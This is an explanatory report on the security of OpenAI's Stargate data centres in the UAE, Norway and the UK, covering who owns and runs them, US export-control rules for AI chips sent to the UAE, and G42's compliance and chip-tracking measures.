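# The security of OpenAI's overseas AI data centres: Stargate UAE, Norway and the United Kingdom

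## What the overseas campuses are, and who builds, owns and runs them

Stargate is OpenAI's programme of very large AI data centres. OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, began it in the United States in January 2025. In May 2025 it announced a plan for a site in Abu Dhabi, the capital of the United Arab Emirates, and over the following months it announced sites in Norway and the United Kingdom. Data centres abroad raise security questions that those in the United States mostly do not. The US government restricts exports of the best AI chips, chiefly to keep them from China, and somebody has to make sure that chips sent to a friendly country stay there. The models that run on the chips are worth stealing. The buildings also stand on the territory of a state with its own interests, and the Emirati site is within reach of Iranian missiles.

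### Chips, megawatts and weights

An AI chip is a processor that does a vast number of multiplications at once, which is most of the computation in a modern AI model. Nvidia, an American company, designs the leading ones. A cluster is thousands of these chips wired together so that they can work on a single job.

Developers usually give a cluster's size as the electricity it draws. A megawatt is a million watts, and a gigawatt is a thousand megawatts, about the output of one large nuclear reactor. Nvidia's GB300, the system planned for Abu Dhabi, has 72 chips in each server, and the analyst firm TrendForce put the draw of each server at about 140 kilowatts, according to Gulf Today's *UAE to build the world's largest set of AI data centres* (2025). At that rate, 200 megawatts would run about 1,400 servers, or 100,000 chips. This assumes that all 200 megawatts goes to the servers. If the figure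 covers the whole site, cooling would use some of the power and fewer chips could run.

Training is the long computation that produces a model's weights, the numbers that make up the finished model. Inference is running that model to answer users. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without the developer, and the developer cannot turn the copy off. Training an advanced model can cost billions of dollars, as Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kourabi (2025) pointed out in *AI Arrives In The Middle East*, but the weights take up only a few terabytes and fit on storage sold in computer shops.

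Inference, or running a trained model, requires the model's weights to be in the data centre. A data centre that never trains models can therefore still hold their weights, the most valuable thing there to steal. The concern is mainly about frontier models, the most capable at a given time.

### Stargate UAE

On 15 May 2025, during President Trump's visit to Abu Dhabi, the American and Emirati governments announced a plan for a 5-gigawatt UAE–US AI Campus, the largest outside the United States. A week later, six companies announced that Stargate UAE would be the campus's first gigawatt. The companies were OpenAI; G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company; the American cloud provider Oracle; Nvidia; Cisco, which makes network equipment; and the Japanese investment group SoftBank.

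Stargate UAE was the first project of "OpenAI for Countries", OpenAI's offer to help governments build their own AI capacity in coordination with Washington. OpenAI wrote in *Introducing Stargate UAE* that it wanted ten such partnerships to begin with. Under the deal, Abu Dhabi would get the cluster and the UAE would invest in US Stargate sites, in addition to an earlier promise to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States. The UAE also agreed to cut its AI ties with China, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026).

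OpenAI presented the location as a way to reach people, since up to half the world's population lives within 2,000 miles of the site. Being close to users shortens response times, which is a reason to run inference there. OpenAI also called Stargate its plan for "frontier-scale compute capacity around the world", which could include training.

Coverage of the project uses "first phase" in two senses. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), it means the whole gigawatt. In most later reports, it means the first 200 megawatts, housed in two 100-megawatt buildings.

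Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus* reports that Khazna, the G42 subsidiary that develops the site, has finished construction on those two buildings and is starting commissioning. In this stage, engineers test power, cooling and networks before the machines take on real work. Nagraj (2026), in *UAE–US AI Campus*, reported the same news on 8 December 2026. A photo caption in that article describes the first phase of the campus as complete, but that is true only of the two buildings.

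The first 200 megawatts are slightly behind schedule. In December 2025 Khaldoon Al Mubarak, who heads Abu Dhabi's sovereign wealth fund Mubadala, expected them to be ready in the third quarter of 2026, according to The National's *Stargate UAE's first phase to be completed in third quarter of 2026* (2025). More than 5,000 people were then working on the site. By June 2026 the target was the end of the year, according to TradeArabia's *Largest AI campus outside of US to open in Abu Dhabi* (2026). That is a short delay for a building site in a country that came under missile attack that spring. The attacks have had a larger effect on the other four gigawatts, which the authorities are now likely to spread over several places.

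A first shipment of American AI chips for the campus had reached the UAE by the end of May 2026, according to SceneNow's *UAE Receives First Batch of US AI Chips as $1.4T Partnership Expands* (2026). Delivery alone does not mean that a cluster is close to working.

The best public estimates of what the site will amount to come from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware. Because chips of different generations differ so much in speed, it counts in H100-equivalents: the number of H100s, Nvidia's leading chip of 2023, that would do the same work. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* gives these figures:

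| Stage | Computing power | Capital cost | Epoch AI's date |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 200 megawatts | 253,000 H100-equivalents | $7.6 billion | December 2026 |
| Full gigawatt | 2,021,000 H100-equivalents | $37.9 billion | January 2028 (median) |

All of this is projected. When Epoch AI updated the entry on 18 November 2026, it still listed the computing power on site as zero. Its latest satellite image was taken a year earlier.

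The first row agrees with TrendForce's count if one GB300 chip does the work of about two and a half H100s. The second row gives 2.02 million H100-equivalents for a gigawatt, but machines like those in the first row would provide only about 1.27 million. Epoch AI must therefore expect the later buildings to hold newer chips that do about 75 per cent more work per megawatt. The partners have so far named only the GB300, so whether the site ever reaches two million depends partly on which future chips the US government approves for export.

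January 2028 also looks early for the full gigawatt. In the November 2025 image, Epoch AI saw the two buildings and no clear sign of others. Its optimistic case assumed that eight more would be built in parallel from December 2025, each taking a year and a half, with the full gigawatt ready in the third quarter of 2027. It then added some months to allow for staggered starts. But a year later, Khazna is only now mobilising for the next phase. If the remaining buildings start now and take as long as the first two did, the full gigawatt cannot be ready before about mid-2028.

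Sources give similar costs for Stargate UAE's one gigawatt. Reuters has put it at $30 billion, and the UAE's AI minister, Omar Al Olama, has said it will cost more than that, according to The National's *Stargate UAE data centre to cost more than 30bn, AI minister says* (2026). Epoch AI's figure of $37.9 billion is consistent with his statement.

### Who does what

G42 leads the whole campus, as both builder and landlord. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, who controls the company, is the president's brother and the UAE's national security adviser, and he chairs the state's council on artificial intelligence. It is unusual for the person who controls a data-centre landlord to hold such government posts.

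G42's data-centre arm is Khazna. Its cloud arm, Core42, runs AI chips and rents out access to them in the UAE and other countries. Patel and colleagues described Microsoft as G42's biggest customer and as a $1.5 billion investor with a board seat, so Stargate is not G42's only tie to American AI.

The partners set out their roles in a joint launch statement on 22 May 2025, reproduced in *Global tech alliance launches 'Stargate UAE'* (2025) on Mohamed bin Zayed's website. G42 would build the cluster, and OpenAI and Oracle would operate it. Nvidia would supply the GB300 systems, and Cisco the networking and security. The statement lists SoftBank as a partner but gives it no task. The contracts are not public, and the table below separates what the partners have announced from what outsiders have worked out.

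| Role | Who | How well established |
|---|---|---|
| Buildings | Khazna, for G42 | Announced. The launch statement gives no owner for the land |
| Making the chips | Nvidia | Announced, for GB300 systems |
| Owning the chips | G42, "likely" | Inferred by Epoch AI; Oracle may own some or all |
| Operating the cluster | OpenAI and Oracle | Announced. The split between them, and what is left to G42, is unpublished |
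| Network and security equipment | Cisco | Announced. The terms are unpublished |
| Finance | G42, by press accounts | Reported. SoftBank's share, if any, is unpublished |
| Using the cluster | OpenAI | Announced in outline. The models it will run there are unpublished |
| Power | Nuclear, solar and gas | Announced. The mix is unpublished |

Chip ownership is the least certain detail. In October 2025 the US government approved exports to the UAE only for American companies such as Oracle, Bloomberg reported. G42, which was left out, responded that it had the safeguards to both house and own the most advanced chips, according to Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks* (2025). Six weeks later, Nvidia was to sell G42 about 35,000 of its latest chips, which Semafor's *Abu Dhabi's G42 secures Nvidia chips but says needs far more* (2025) described as what the company needed to deliver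 the first phase.

At TrendForce's rate, 35,000 chips draw about 68 megawatts, a third of what the two buildings can power. Either G42 has since received more chips, or the buildings will open partly empty, or someone else owns the rest. Semafor listed customers for those 35,000 chips ranging from large cloud companies to energy and health care firms, and did not single out OpenAI. Epoch AI's "likely" is a fair reading of these reports, but they would fit mixed ownership at least as well, with some racks belonging to G42 and some to Oracle. Epoch AI writes that "G42 and/or Oracle" can acquire chips for the site.

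US companies are due to help operate Stargate UAE, but it is unclear what operating it includes. Howard Lutnick, the US Commerce Secretary, promised at the unveiling that "American companies will operate the data centres", as quoted in the UAE Embassy's *UAE, US Presidents attend unveiling of Phase 1*. The body of the same release describes the campus as "operated in partnership with several US companies", which is weaker because it implies a non-American partner. Operating could mean only running the software on the servers, or it could also include guarding the site and running the cooling plant. Khazna's usual business is colocation, in which the landlord provides the building, power and cooling, and the customer manages the computers. If Stargate UAE follows that pattern, Emirati staff will control access to the building, and Oracle's or OpenAI's engineers will control access to the computers.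 This is a guess based on how the industry usually works, and the partners have not confirmed it.

Cisco's involvement began with a memorandum of understanding to join Stargate UAE as a "preferred technology partner", according to IEEE ComSoc's *OpenAI partners with G42 to build giant data center for Stargate UAE* (2025). Such a memorandum records an intention and normally doesn't oblige anyone to buy anything.

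The Decoder reported that G42 funds the project. Semafor's *Abu Dhabi's G42 eyes chip options beyond Nvidia* named MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company, as a partner of OpenAI alongside SoftBank and Oracle. The launch statement does not commit SoftBank to paying for the Abu Dhabi campus, though SoftBank is an obvious candidate because it is one of the companies behind Stargate in the United States. South Korea joined in November 2025, agreeing to supply computing power and energy infrastructure and to help build the power grid.

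Other parties besides OpenAI will have an interest in the machines. Larry Ellison, Oracle's chairman, has said that every Emirati government agency and commercial institution will be able to connect its data to the most advanced models through the cluster. If the rest of the campus goes ahead, it will have other tenants. The campus's computing power is reserved for the handful of giant American cloud companies known as hyperscalers and for other cloud providers that win approval, according to the Commerce Department's release. In October 2025 G42 was in advanced talks with Google, Microsoft and the chip companies AMD, Cerebras and Qualcomm, according to Semafor's *Massive Stargate UAE data center takes shape* (2025).

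### Why owner, operator and user are separate questions

The site can be both American and Emirati, though public argument tends to ask which one it is. Different companies can fill different roles there, and the risks vary by role. In the arrangement that the reports make most likely, G42 owns at least some of the chips, Khazna owns the building, Oracle administers the servers, and OpenAI's model runs on them.

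The owner of the chips can sell or move them. If they end up with somebody the US government has not approved, that is diversion, and the safeguards against it are the owner's honesty and the guards at the loading dock. The operator's administrators decide who gets an account and what the machines run, so a careless operator could rent computing time to a Chinese company through a front without a single chip leaving Abu Dhabi. Administrators are also well placed to get at the model weights, as is anyone with physical access to the servers, though by a different route and regardless of who owns the machines. OpenAI, as the user, chooses which models to put there and therefore how much could be lost.

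A safeguard for one of these roles may therefore do nothing for another. David Sacks, as White House AI czar, argued that preventing diversion was not difficult, because one only had to "send someone to a datacenter and count the server racks". That is a sensible check on the owner, but it would not detect that someone had copied the model weights. Similarly, Lutnick's assurance that Americans will operate the data centres is relevant to who can log in, but much less to what happens if the Emirati state, on whose soil the data centres stand, wants something that Washington does not.

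### The European sites

For its two European projects, OpenAI instead worked with Nscale, a British neocloud (a company that mainly rents out AI chips). Stargate Norway was to stand near Narvik, in the far north of the country, and Stargate UK was to include a site in north-east England. In April 2026 the Norwegian site changed hands and OpenAI paused the British one. Of the three, only the Abu Dhabi campus is still being built under the Stargate name.

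## How US export rules let AI chips into the UAE

Between late 2023 and July 2026, anyone sending a leading American AI chip to the UAE needed an export licence, which is US government permission for a particular shipment. Since then, some buyers have not needed one. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces these rules. It can attach conditions to a licence, which has given the US government a say in how G42 runs its data centres.

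The rules apply even to chips that never pass through the United States. Factories in Taiwan make most of Nvidia's AI chips using American technology, which is enough under American law to bring the chips under US control. Once a chip is in Abu Dhabi, its holder may still need a licence to send it to another country, or even to hand it to a different user inside the UAE, which the regulations call an in-country transfer.

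### From the 2023 requirement to the AI Diffusion Rule

US export regulations sort countries into groups with codes such as D:4 and A:5. In October 2023 BIS extended its licence requirement for advanced AI chips, which it had aimed mainly at China, to the countries in groups D:1, D:4 and D:5. The UAE was in D:4, the group for countries that raise concerns about missile technology, including rockets and drones. A G42 order for H100s therefore needed a licence.

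Applying for repeated licences is awkward for a company that buys tens of thousands of chips. In late 2024 BIS created a way to approve data-centre operators in advance. An operator that met certain conditions could become a "validated end user" and receive chips without a licence for each shipment.

In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration replaced this patchwork with a worldwide system, the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule aimed to keep advanced AI away from hostile actors while still letting countries and companies that accepted security measures buy large clusters, according to the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. It divided the world into three tiers. Close allies were exempt from most of the restrictions, China and other countries under a US arms embargo remained barred, and most other countries,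 including the UAE, could import only a limited amount of computing power. The rule also covered exports of some models' weights.

Companies could get round the middle tier's limits by becoming validated end users, but the terms depended on their nationality. According to a summary on the legal site JD Supra, companies with headquarters in the United States or a close ally could apply for "universal" status, which covered data centres in many countries. A company from the middle tier, such as G42, could apply only for "national" status. Microsoft and G42 could therefore have built identical data centres in Abu Dhabi under different terms. The Trump administration later scrapped the rule but kept this distinction.

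Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule, but on 13 May BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. The text stayed in the regulations until BIS rescinded most of it on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

The limits on the UAE's imports were gone, but BIS continued to enforce the licence requirement for D:4 countries, including the UAE. Norway and the United Kingdom were in none of the three groups, so OpenAI's partners there could buy the same chips without a licence.

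### The May 2025 framework and the chip quota

On the day BIS dropped the Diffusion Rule, Bloomberg reported that American officials were negotiating to let the UAE import more than a million of Nvidia's most advanced chips. G42 would get a fifth of them, according to Invezz's account of the report, *US considers deal to let UAE import over a million advanced Nvidia* (2025). The US and UAE signed an AI cooperation framework that week, during President Trump's visit. TNW's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres* puts the quota at up to 500,000 chips a year.

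These numbers come from the press, and officials have not confirmed them in any of the export rules, but they fit the scale of the campus. At 72 chips and about 140 kilowatts per Nvidia GB300 server, the figures used earlier, a year's quota of 500,000 chips would fill about 6,900 servers and draw about 970 megawatts. The 5-gigawatt campus would therefore take about five years to fill if every chip went there. G42's fifth of the quota, 100,000 chips a year, would be just about enough for the first two buildings.

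In return, the UAE promised to invest in American data centres. BIS's July 2026 announcement, *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE*, calls these "matching investments" and reports that the UAE has reaffirmed the commitment. BIS did not publish a formula for matching, so outsiders cannot tell how much the UAE must spend for each chip it imports.

The proposal met resistance in Congress from the start. John Moolenaar, the senior Republican on the House committee on China, demanded "verifiable guardrails" and pointed to G42's past ties to the Chinese company Huawei, according to Fortune's *US mulls letting UAE buy over a million leading Nvidia chips* (2025). The framework did not authorise any chip exports, so exporters still had to apply to BIS, which was slow to decide.

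### The first approvals, and how much they could power

After the first licences, in October 2025, had gone only to American companies, Semafor described G42's own applications as "in limbo".

The US Commerce Department approved G42's purchases on 19 November 2025 (Pietsch, 2025, *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department*). It authorised G42 and Humain, a Saudi AI company, to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s each, according to its *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*. Presumably, the companies can buy other models up to the same total computing power. Both had to meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements". G42 (2025) announced the next day that the approval would speed up work on Stargate UAE.

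Six months after the framework, G42 had permission for 35,000 chips, about a third of its reported share for one year. At 72 chips per server, that is 486 servers, each filling one rack. Together they would draw the 68 megawatts calculated earlier, about a third of the 200 megawatts planned for the first two buildings.

Peng Xiao, G42's chief executive, nevertheless said in January 2026 that the first deliveries would bring the initial 200 megawatts online, TNW reported. Two things could narrow the gap. If the 200 megawatts covers the whole site, and cooling and other equipment take a quarter of it, the servers have 150 megawatts and the 35,000 chips use 45 per cent of that. Nvidia also uses the name GB300 for a module with two AI chips on it. If the department was counting modules, G42 could buy 70,000 chips, which would draw 136 megawatts, close to the 150 available. But the department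 wrote "Nvidia Blackwell chips (GB300s)", which plainly means 35,000 single chips. In that case, most of the computing power in the two buildings has to come from chips outside this approval.

Those chips could belong to Oracle, which already had its own approval. G42 could also have bought more after July 2026, when it stopped needing licences. But the first shipment for the campus had reached the UAE by the end of May 2026, so it must have been exported under a licence.

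### The draft rule of March 2026

When BIS abandoned the Diffusion Rule, it promised a simpler replacement. It sent a draft to other agencies in late February 2026, and details reached the press within days. Bloomberg's *US Mulls Requiring Permits for Global Nvidia, AMD AI Chip Sales* (2026) reported that, under the draft, companies would need US permission for virtually all AI chip exports, to any country.

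The conditions grew stricter with the size of the order. TrendForce, drawing on a Reuters report, described them roughly as follows:

| Size of order or installation | What the draft would have involved |
|---|---|
| Under 1,000 chips | Possibly a licence. To qualify for an exemption, the chipmaker would monitor the chips and the buyer would run software that stops them from being linked into large clusters |
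| Up to 100,000 chips | Possibly assurances from the buyer's government to the US government |
| Around 200,000 chips | Possibly on-site inspections by US officials |

*US Commerce Department withdraws planned rule on AI chip exports* (Freifeld, 2026) reports that, for exports of 200,000 chips or more, the administration was also considering requiring the buyer's country to invest in American data centres or give security guarantees. The full gigawatt of Stargate UAE would need about half a million GB300s, well over that threshold. But the UAE already needed licences and had already promised to invest, so the draft rule would have changed little for it. The rule would have affected countries such as Norway and the United Kingdom more, because they would have faced demands similar to those the UAE had already accepted.

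On 13 March the department withdrew the draft without giving a reason. An administration official described it as preliminary, according to Bloomberg's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026). A former official told Freifeld that the withdrawal probably reflected disagreement within the administration over how to lead in AI while protecting national security. The department had called the Biden rule "burdensome, overreaching, and disastrous", but people familiar with the new draft thought it looked burdensome too.

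Four months later BIS issued a rule for the UAE alone.

### The July 2026 rule

The rule took effect on 10 July 2026. BIS cited the UAE's status as a "Major Defense Partner" of the United States and its support for Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran earlier that year. *New report reveals how the United Arab Emirates*, by the Senate Banking Committee's Democratic staff, raises the possibility that an Emirati investment in the Trump family's cryptocurrency company influenced American policy.

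The rule moved the UAE out of groups D:3 and D:4 and into A:5, which includes India, South Korea and many European countries. The move makes trade in most goods easier, but on its own it would have loosened controls on AI chips much more than BIS wanted. BIS applies the chip licence requirement to countries in the D groups and generally exempts those in A:5, so almost any company in the UAE could have imported GB300s without a licence.

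In *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, published in the Federal Register, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) kept a licence requirement that names the UAE. Exporters still need a licence to send advanced AI chips to the UAE, or to transfer them within it, unless "the ultimate consignee and all end users" are on the approved-entity list in Supplement No. 8 to Part 740 of the export regulations.

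Under the regulations, the ultimate consignee is the party abroad that receives the goods on its own account, not as a shipping agent. An end user is someone abroad who receives and ultimately uses the goods. The purchaser does not have to be on the list, so someone else, such as SoftBank, could pay for the chips without creating a need for a licence, provided it neither received nor used them.

| Party | Licence needed for AI chips? | End date |
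|---|---|---|
| UAE government agencies, including the armed forces | No | None |
| G42 and Core42, its cloud company | No | 6 April 2027 |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries | No | None |
| MGX | Yes, but BIS intends to review applications favourably | Not applicable |
| Khazna, SoftBank and other companies not on the list | Yes | Not applicable |

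The entries do not limit quantity. The quota of 500,000 chips a year may still be part of the framework between the two governments, but it is not in the export regulations, so a customs officer could not stop a shipment for exceeding it.

Under the government entry, the UAE's armed forces can import the same chips as OpenAI, and their approval has no end date. The approval does not cover state-owned corporations or government contractors, so a ministry cannot use it to supply a company with chips.

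American companies can also use a standing permission called Strategic Trade Authorization, which is not available to the Emirati companies G42 and Core42. It lets exporters ship many other controlled goods without individual licences if they keep certain records. BIS gives thermal cameras and other security equipment for data centres as examples. An exporter may therefore still need a licence to sell G42 a thermal camera for a data centre, even when the servers there don't require one.

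The list of eight American companies omits some obvious candidates, including Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main rivals. Any company can apply to BIS to join the list. The Secretary of Commerce then has 30 days to decide, in consultation with the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser, and BIS has five more days to tell the applicant. Separate American restrictions on particular users and uses, such as weapons programmes, still apply to listed companies.

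Law firms have warned exporters not to overestimate the effect of the UAE's upgraded status. Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Eases US Export Controls for UAE* notes that unlisted buyers still need a licence, and Steptoe's *Department of Commerce Upgrades the UAE to Favorable Export Control Status* advises checking whether each shipment is licence-free. BIS expects only about 50 fewer licence applications a year across all kinds of goods. The number is small because a single chip licence can cover tens of thousands of chips. BIS loses an opportunity to set new conditions each time one of those chip applications is no longer required.

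### Does a shipment to Stargate UAE need a licence?

If GB300 servers were shipped to the next building with OpenAI as the only user, how the export rules apply would depend on who takes delivery, since OpenAI is on the list.

Chips can be shipped without a licence to OpenAI or Oracle and, until 6 April 2027, to G42 or Core42. After that date, a shipment to G42 would need a licence even if OpenAI were still the only user, because the exemption applies only when the consignee and all the users are on the list.

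It is less clear whether Khazna, G42's data-centre arm, is approved, because the list does not name it. The rule extends the American companies' approvals to their subsidiaries, but G42's entry includes only one subsidiary, G42 Cloud Technology, and Core42 has its own entry. This suggests that G42's approval does not cover its other subsidiaries, and that a shipment with Khazna as its ultimate consignee would need a licence. The companies could probably avoid needing one by making G42 the consignee and having the servers delivered to Khazna's building, with Khazna acting only as landlord.

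An unlisted company, such as an Emirati oil producer, might rent part of the cluster over the internet. This is realistic, since Semafor's list of customers for G42's first 35,000 chips included energy and health care firms. How the rule applies in this case depends on whether a company that rents computing time counts as an end user, which the rule leaves unclear.

Arguably, it does. The exemption applies only if all end users are on the list, and a company that runs its software on the same thousand chips for three years is using them in the ordinary sense. On this reading, Nvidia would need a licence if it knew about the oil producer when it shipped the servers. Renting to a new tenant later could also count as an in-country transfer, which would need a licence even though no chip had moved.

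The oil producer is better read as a customer of the end user, because the regulations define an end user as someone who both receives and uses the goods, and the oil producer never receives the chips. The list is stronger evidence for this reading. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle rent computers to thousands of businesses, and Core42 does the same on a smaller scale. If each of those businesses counted as an end user, the cloud companies would need licences for nearly everything they installed in the UAE. Being on the list would then be almost worthless to them, which BIS is very unlikely to have intended.

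BIS's later action also fits this reading. In November 2026 it added a separate control on data centres that provide large amounts of computing power to Chinese-owned companies. BIS (2026) presented this as a way to stop customers from using remote access to get round existing restrictions. The control would have been largely unnecessary in the UAE if renting a chip already made someone an end user.

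So the shipment probably needs no licence in the oil producer's case, unless one of the separate restrictions applies. A cautious exporter would still ask BIS for an opinion. The answer would change if the oil producer bought its own servers and rented only floor space for them, because it would then receive the chips as well as use them. The text gives little guidance on the case in between, where a tenant leases an entire hall and controls everything in it but does not own the machines.

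If this reading is right, the approved-entity list mainly controls who may hold chips in the UAE. It gives BIS much less control over who uses them, and leaves the companies that rent out the chips to vet ordinary customers.

### G42's deadline

The approvals of G42 and Core42 expire automatically on 6 April 2027 unless BIS gives notice otherwise. That is 270 days after the rule took effect, according to Morrison Foerster's *U.S.-UAE Cooperation Deepens, as BIS Eases Export Control Restrictions on UAE*. A copy of the regulations on CustomsMobile, checked in late August, also gives 6 April. Skadden's *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE* (2026) gives 10 April, and Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) gives "270 days after April 6, 2027", which would be 1 January 2028, but both look like mistakes.

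BIS explained that the two companies will have to apply to keep their status if they "fail to become U.S. companies" by the deadline. It did not define a US company. Elsewhere, the rule refers to companies with headquarters in the United States, but G42 could also try to qualify through American shareholders or by setting up a new American company. Even becoming a US company might not be enough on its own, because the approvals lapse unless BIS acts.

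In July 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that G42 was considering selling shares to American investors, according to the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan's *«وول ستريت جورنال»: «جي 42» تبحث بيع أسهم إلى مستثمرين أمريكيين* (2026). By September, Bloomberg had reported exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to American companies, according to TNW. G42 had made no final decision and declined to comment on the talks. No sale had become public by early December, four months before the deadline.

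A sale on that scale would be difficult to finish in four months. G42 already has American investors, including Microsoft and the private equity firm Silver Lake, but selling a majority stake would require the UAE's national security adviser to give up control of the country's leading AI company. Applying to stay on the list looks much easier. If BIS keeps to its timetable, G42 could apply in late February and have an answer before the deadline. It could also apply for ordinary licences again, as it did in 2025. The deadline therefore mostly gives Washington leverage, because it can ask for something each time G42 needs a renewal.

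American ownership would not fully free G42 from this cycle, because BIS could still withdraw its listing. BIS put the July rule into force without advance notice or public comment, and it could remove a company from the list in the same way, whether or not the company was American. American owners would give G42 more influence in Washington and probably a listing with no end date, but TNW overstates the change when it argues that American ownership "converts a licence into a property right".

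Expiry would not by itself require G42 to give up chips it already had. The licence requirement applies to exports, re-exports and transfers, so existing machines could keep running for their existing users. G42 would need licences for new chips, and probably for many of the replacements for failed ones. Stargate UAE could still grow, because Oracle and OpenAI could take delivery of new servers under their own approvals. G42 would then be the landlord for American-owned machines, much as it would have been under the first licences of October 2025.

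## Security conditions on the UAE operators, and who checks them

G42 accepted security terms from its partner Microsoft a year before OpenAI announced Stargate UAE. It has since built its own compliance system and accepted the conditions of American export licences. The companies and governments involved have described these arrangements in general terms but published very few details.

### The Microsoft–G42 agreement

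Microsoft announced its investment in G42 in April 2024. Microsoft (2024) wrote that a "binding agreement" backed the deal with assurances to the American and Emirati governments. The companies call it the Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement. The name is misleading because the agreement is a contract between two private companies. They consulted both governments and members of Congress from both parties while drafting it.

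In November 2025 Microsoft said the agreement covers the security of buildings and computer systems, limits on exporting or passing on technology, data protection, the responsible use of AI, and "know your customer" checks, in which a cloud company establishes who its customers really are. Both companies must "meet or exceed U.S. standards" in these areas. They have not published the text, so outsiders cannot tell which standards apply.

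Semafor reported in 2024 that the terms bar G42 from using Microsoft's services or AI chips for surveillance and require Microsoft's permission before G42 shares the technology with other governments or militaries. The report is cited in *The United Arab Emirates’ AI Ambitions*, a study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. Semafor also reported that US Defense Department contractors audit the G42 data centres that Microsoft operates, looking for weaknesses China could exploit.

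Microsoft has some practical ways to enforce the agreement. Its president, Brad Smith, sits on G42's board, and G42 promised to move its data platform to Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, which Microsoft could withdraw. Neither company has published the penalties for a breach.

OpenAI, Oracle and G42 have published no equivalent for Stargate UAE. The Microsoft agreement might cover the site, since Microsoft describes it as binding G42 in general. But the 2024 announcement refers to Microsoft and G42's "joint international infrastructure", and Stargate UAE is not a joint project with Microsoft. Even if the agreement does apply, OpenAI probably could not enforce it, because OpenAI is not a party to it.

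### G42's Regulated Technology Environment

G42 has its own security and compliance system for American chips, called the Regulated Technology Environment. When the US approved G42's chip purchases in November 2025, the company said in a press release that this system would govern the chips' use (Medianet, 2025).

Customers must pass screening before they get an account. G42 documents shown to the CSIS researchers in late 2024 describe identity checks, with particular attention to customers who train frontier models. Screening is the main defence against a Chinese company renting computing time through a front company. Whether it would catch a well-disguised front depends on how far G42 traces a customer's ownership, which G42 has not published.

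Access controls cover both physical entry and user accounts. G42 writes that it screens staff, limits what each person is authorised to do, and segregates controlled systems. Segregation presumably means that employees who work on other G42 services cannot access the American chips.

G42 also monitors the system continuously and keeps logs. Investigators can use these to reconstruct who ran what, as long as the administrators under investigation cannot edit them. G42 has not published who, if anyone, outside the company reads the logs.

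The public description gives the least detail about auditing. G42 mentions "auditability" but names no auditor. It describes its controls as aligned with the "principles" of NIST SP 800-53, a US government catalogue of security measures, which is a claim it can make without anyone certifying the controls. By late 2024 G42 had voluntarily adopted over 100 of the catalogue's controls. FedRAMP High, the US standard for cloud services that hold the government's most sensitive unclassified data, requires about 400. G42 may have added more since.

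### The common operating picture

Hardware tracking is the newest part of the plan. In early 2026, after the UAE joined Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on AI and supply chains, G42 announced plans to build a "common operating picture". This is a military term for a single, up-to-date view that everyone involved can see. The system would show where G42's American chips are, who controls them and whether their use is authorised.

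G42 has not explained how it would verify a chip's location. In one method, a trusted server nearby sends the chip a message, which the chip signs with a secret key and returns. Signals cannot travel faster than light, so a reply within a thousandth of a second proves that the chip is less than 150 kilometres away. *Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026 by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes location verification as a key proposal for enforcing export controls. Location verification would show if somebody had shipped a rack to another country, but not if a Chinese customer was logging in to a rack still in Abu Dhabi.

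G42 plans to track use by the token, the fragment of a word that a language model reads or writes. Token counts could show that an account was using far more computing power than its stated business needed. But they can't distinguish a front company from a legitimate customer, so their usefulness depends on how well customers are screened. Customers that rent whole servers and run their own software would be even harder to track, because G42 might not see their tokens.

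It is unclear how much of this system exists. G42 wrote about what it "intends to deploy". *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership*, from the UAE Embassy, describes a pilot but lists the tracking of every token in the present tense, as if it were already running. G42's wording is the safer guide, since G42 is building the system.

The embassy also quotes Jacob Helberg, the US Under Secretary of State for Economic Affairs, who called the plan "a voluntary framework" that "could allow" American policymakers total transparency. Helberg called it "a welcome step" at a congressional hearing, which the embassy dates to February 2025 but which must have taken place in 2026. His remarks express political support for the plan and are not test results. BIS, rather than Helberg's State Department, licenses AI chips. If the framework is voluntary, G42 could abandon it without breaking American law,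 unless BIS has also made it a licence condition.

### What outsiders have seen

The CSIS study gives the most detailed outside account. Its four authors travelled to the UAE in late 2024 and toured a 21-megawatt data centre that G42 and Khazna had built for Microsoft. They found nothing to contradict the companies' claim that the site's security matched normal American commercial practice, but wrote that they could not fully verify G42's claims. The UAE government paid travel costs for some of the delegation but had no say in the study.

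Even a full confirmation would have been incomplete evidence of Stargate UAE's security. According to the paper, commercial security is mostly designed to protect privacy and stop criminals, and it may not withstand an attack by a state. The visit also took place before Stargate UAE was announced, so it is evidence about G42's habits, not about the new site. The Defense Department contractors' audits would be better evidence, but they too concern Microsoft's data centres, and nobody has published their findings.

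G42's November 2025 release describes the Regulated Technology Environment as "approved under" Commerce Department and BIS guidelines. That could mean that BIS examined and approved the system, or only that G42 designed it to follow BIS's guidance. BIS has not published an approval that would show which is correct.

### The conditions of November 2025

The Commerce Department made that month's approvals conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements". Pietsch reported that BIS was "engaging" with G42 and Humain about the requirements and would monitor compliance. This suggests some details were not yet settled when the department announced the approvals.

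The department has not published what security standard G42 must meet, how often it must report, whether American officials may enter the buildings, or what happens after a breach. It is also unknown whether the Regulated Technology Environment is a condition.

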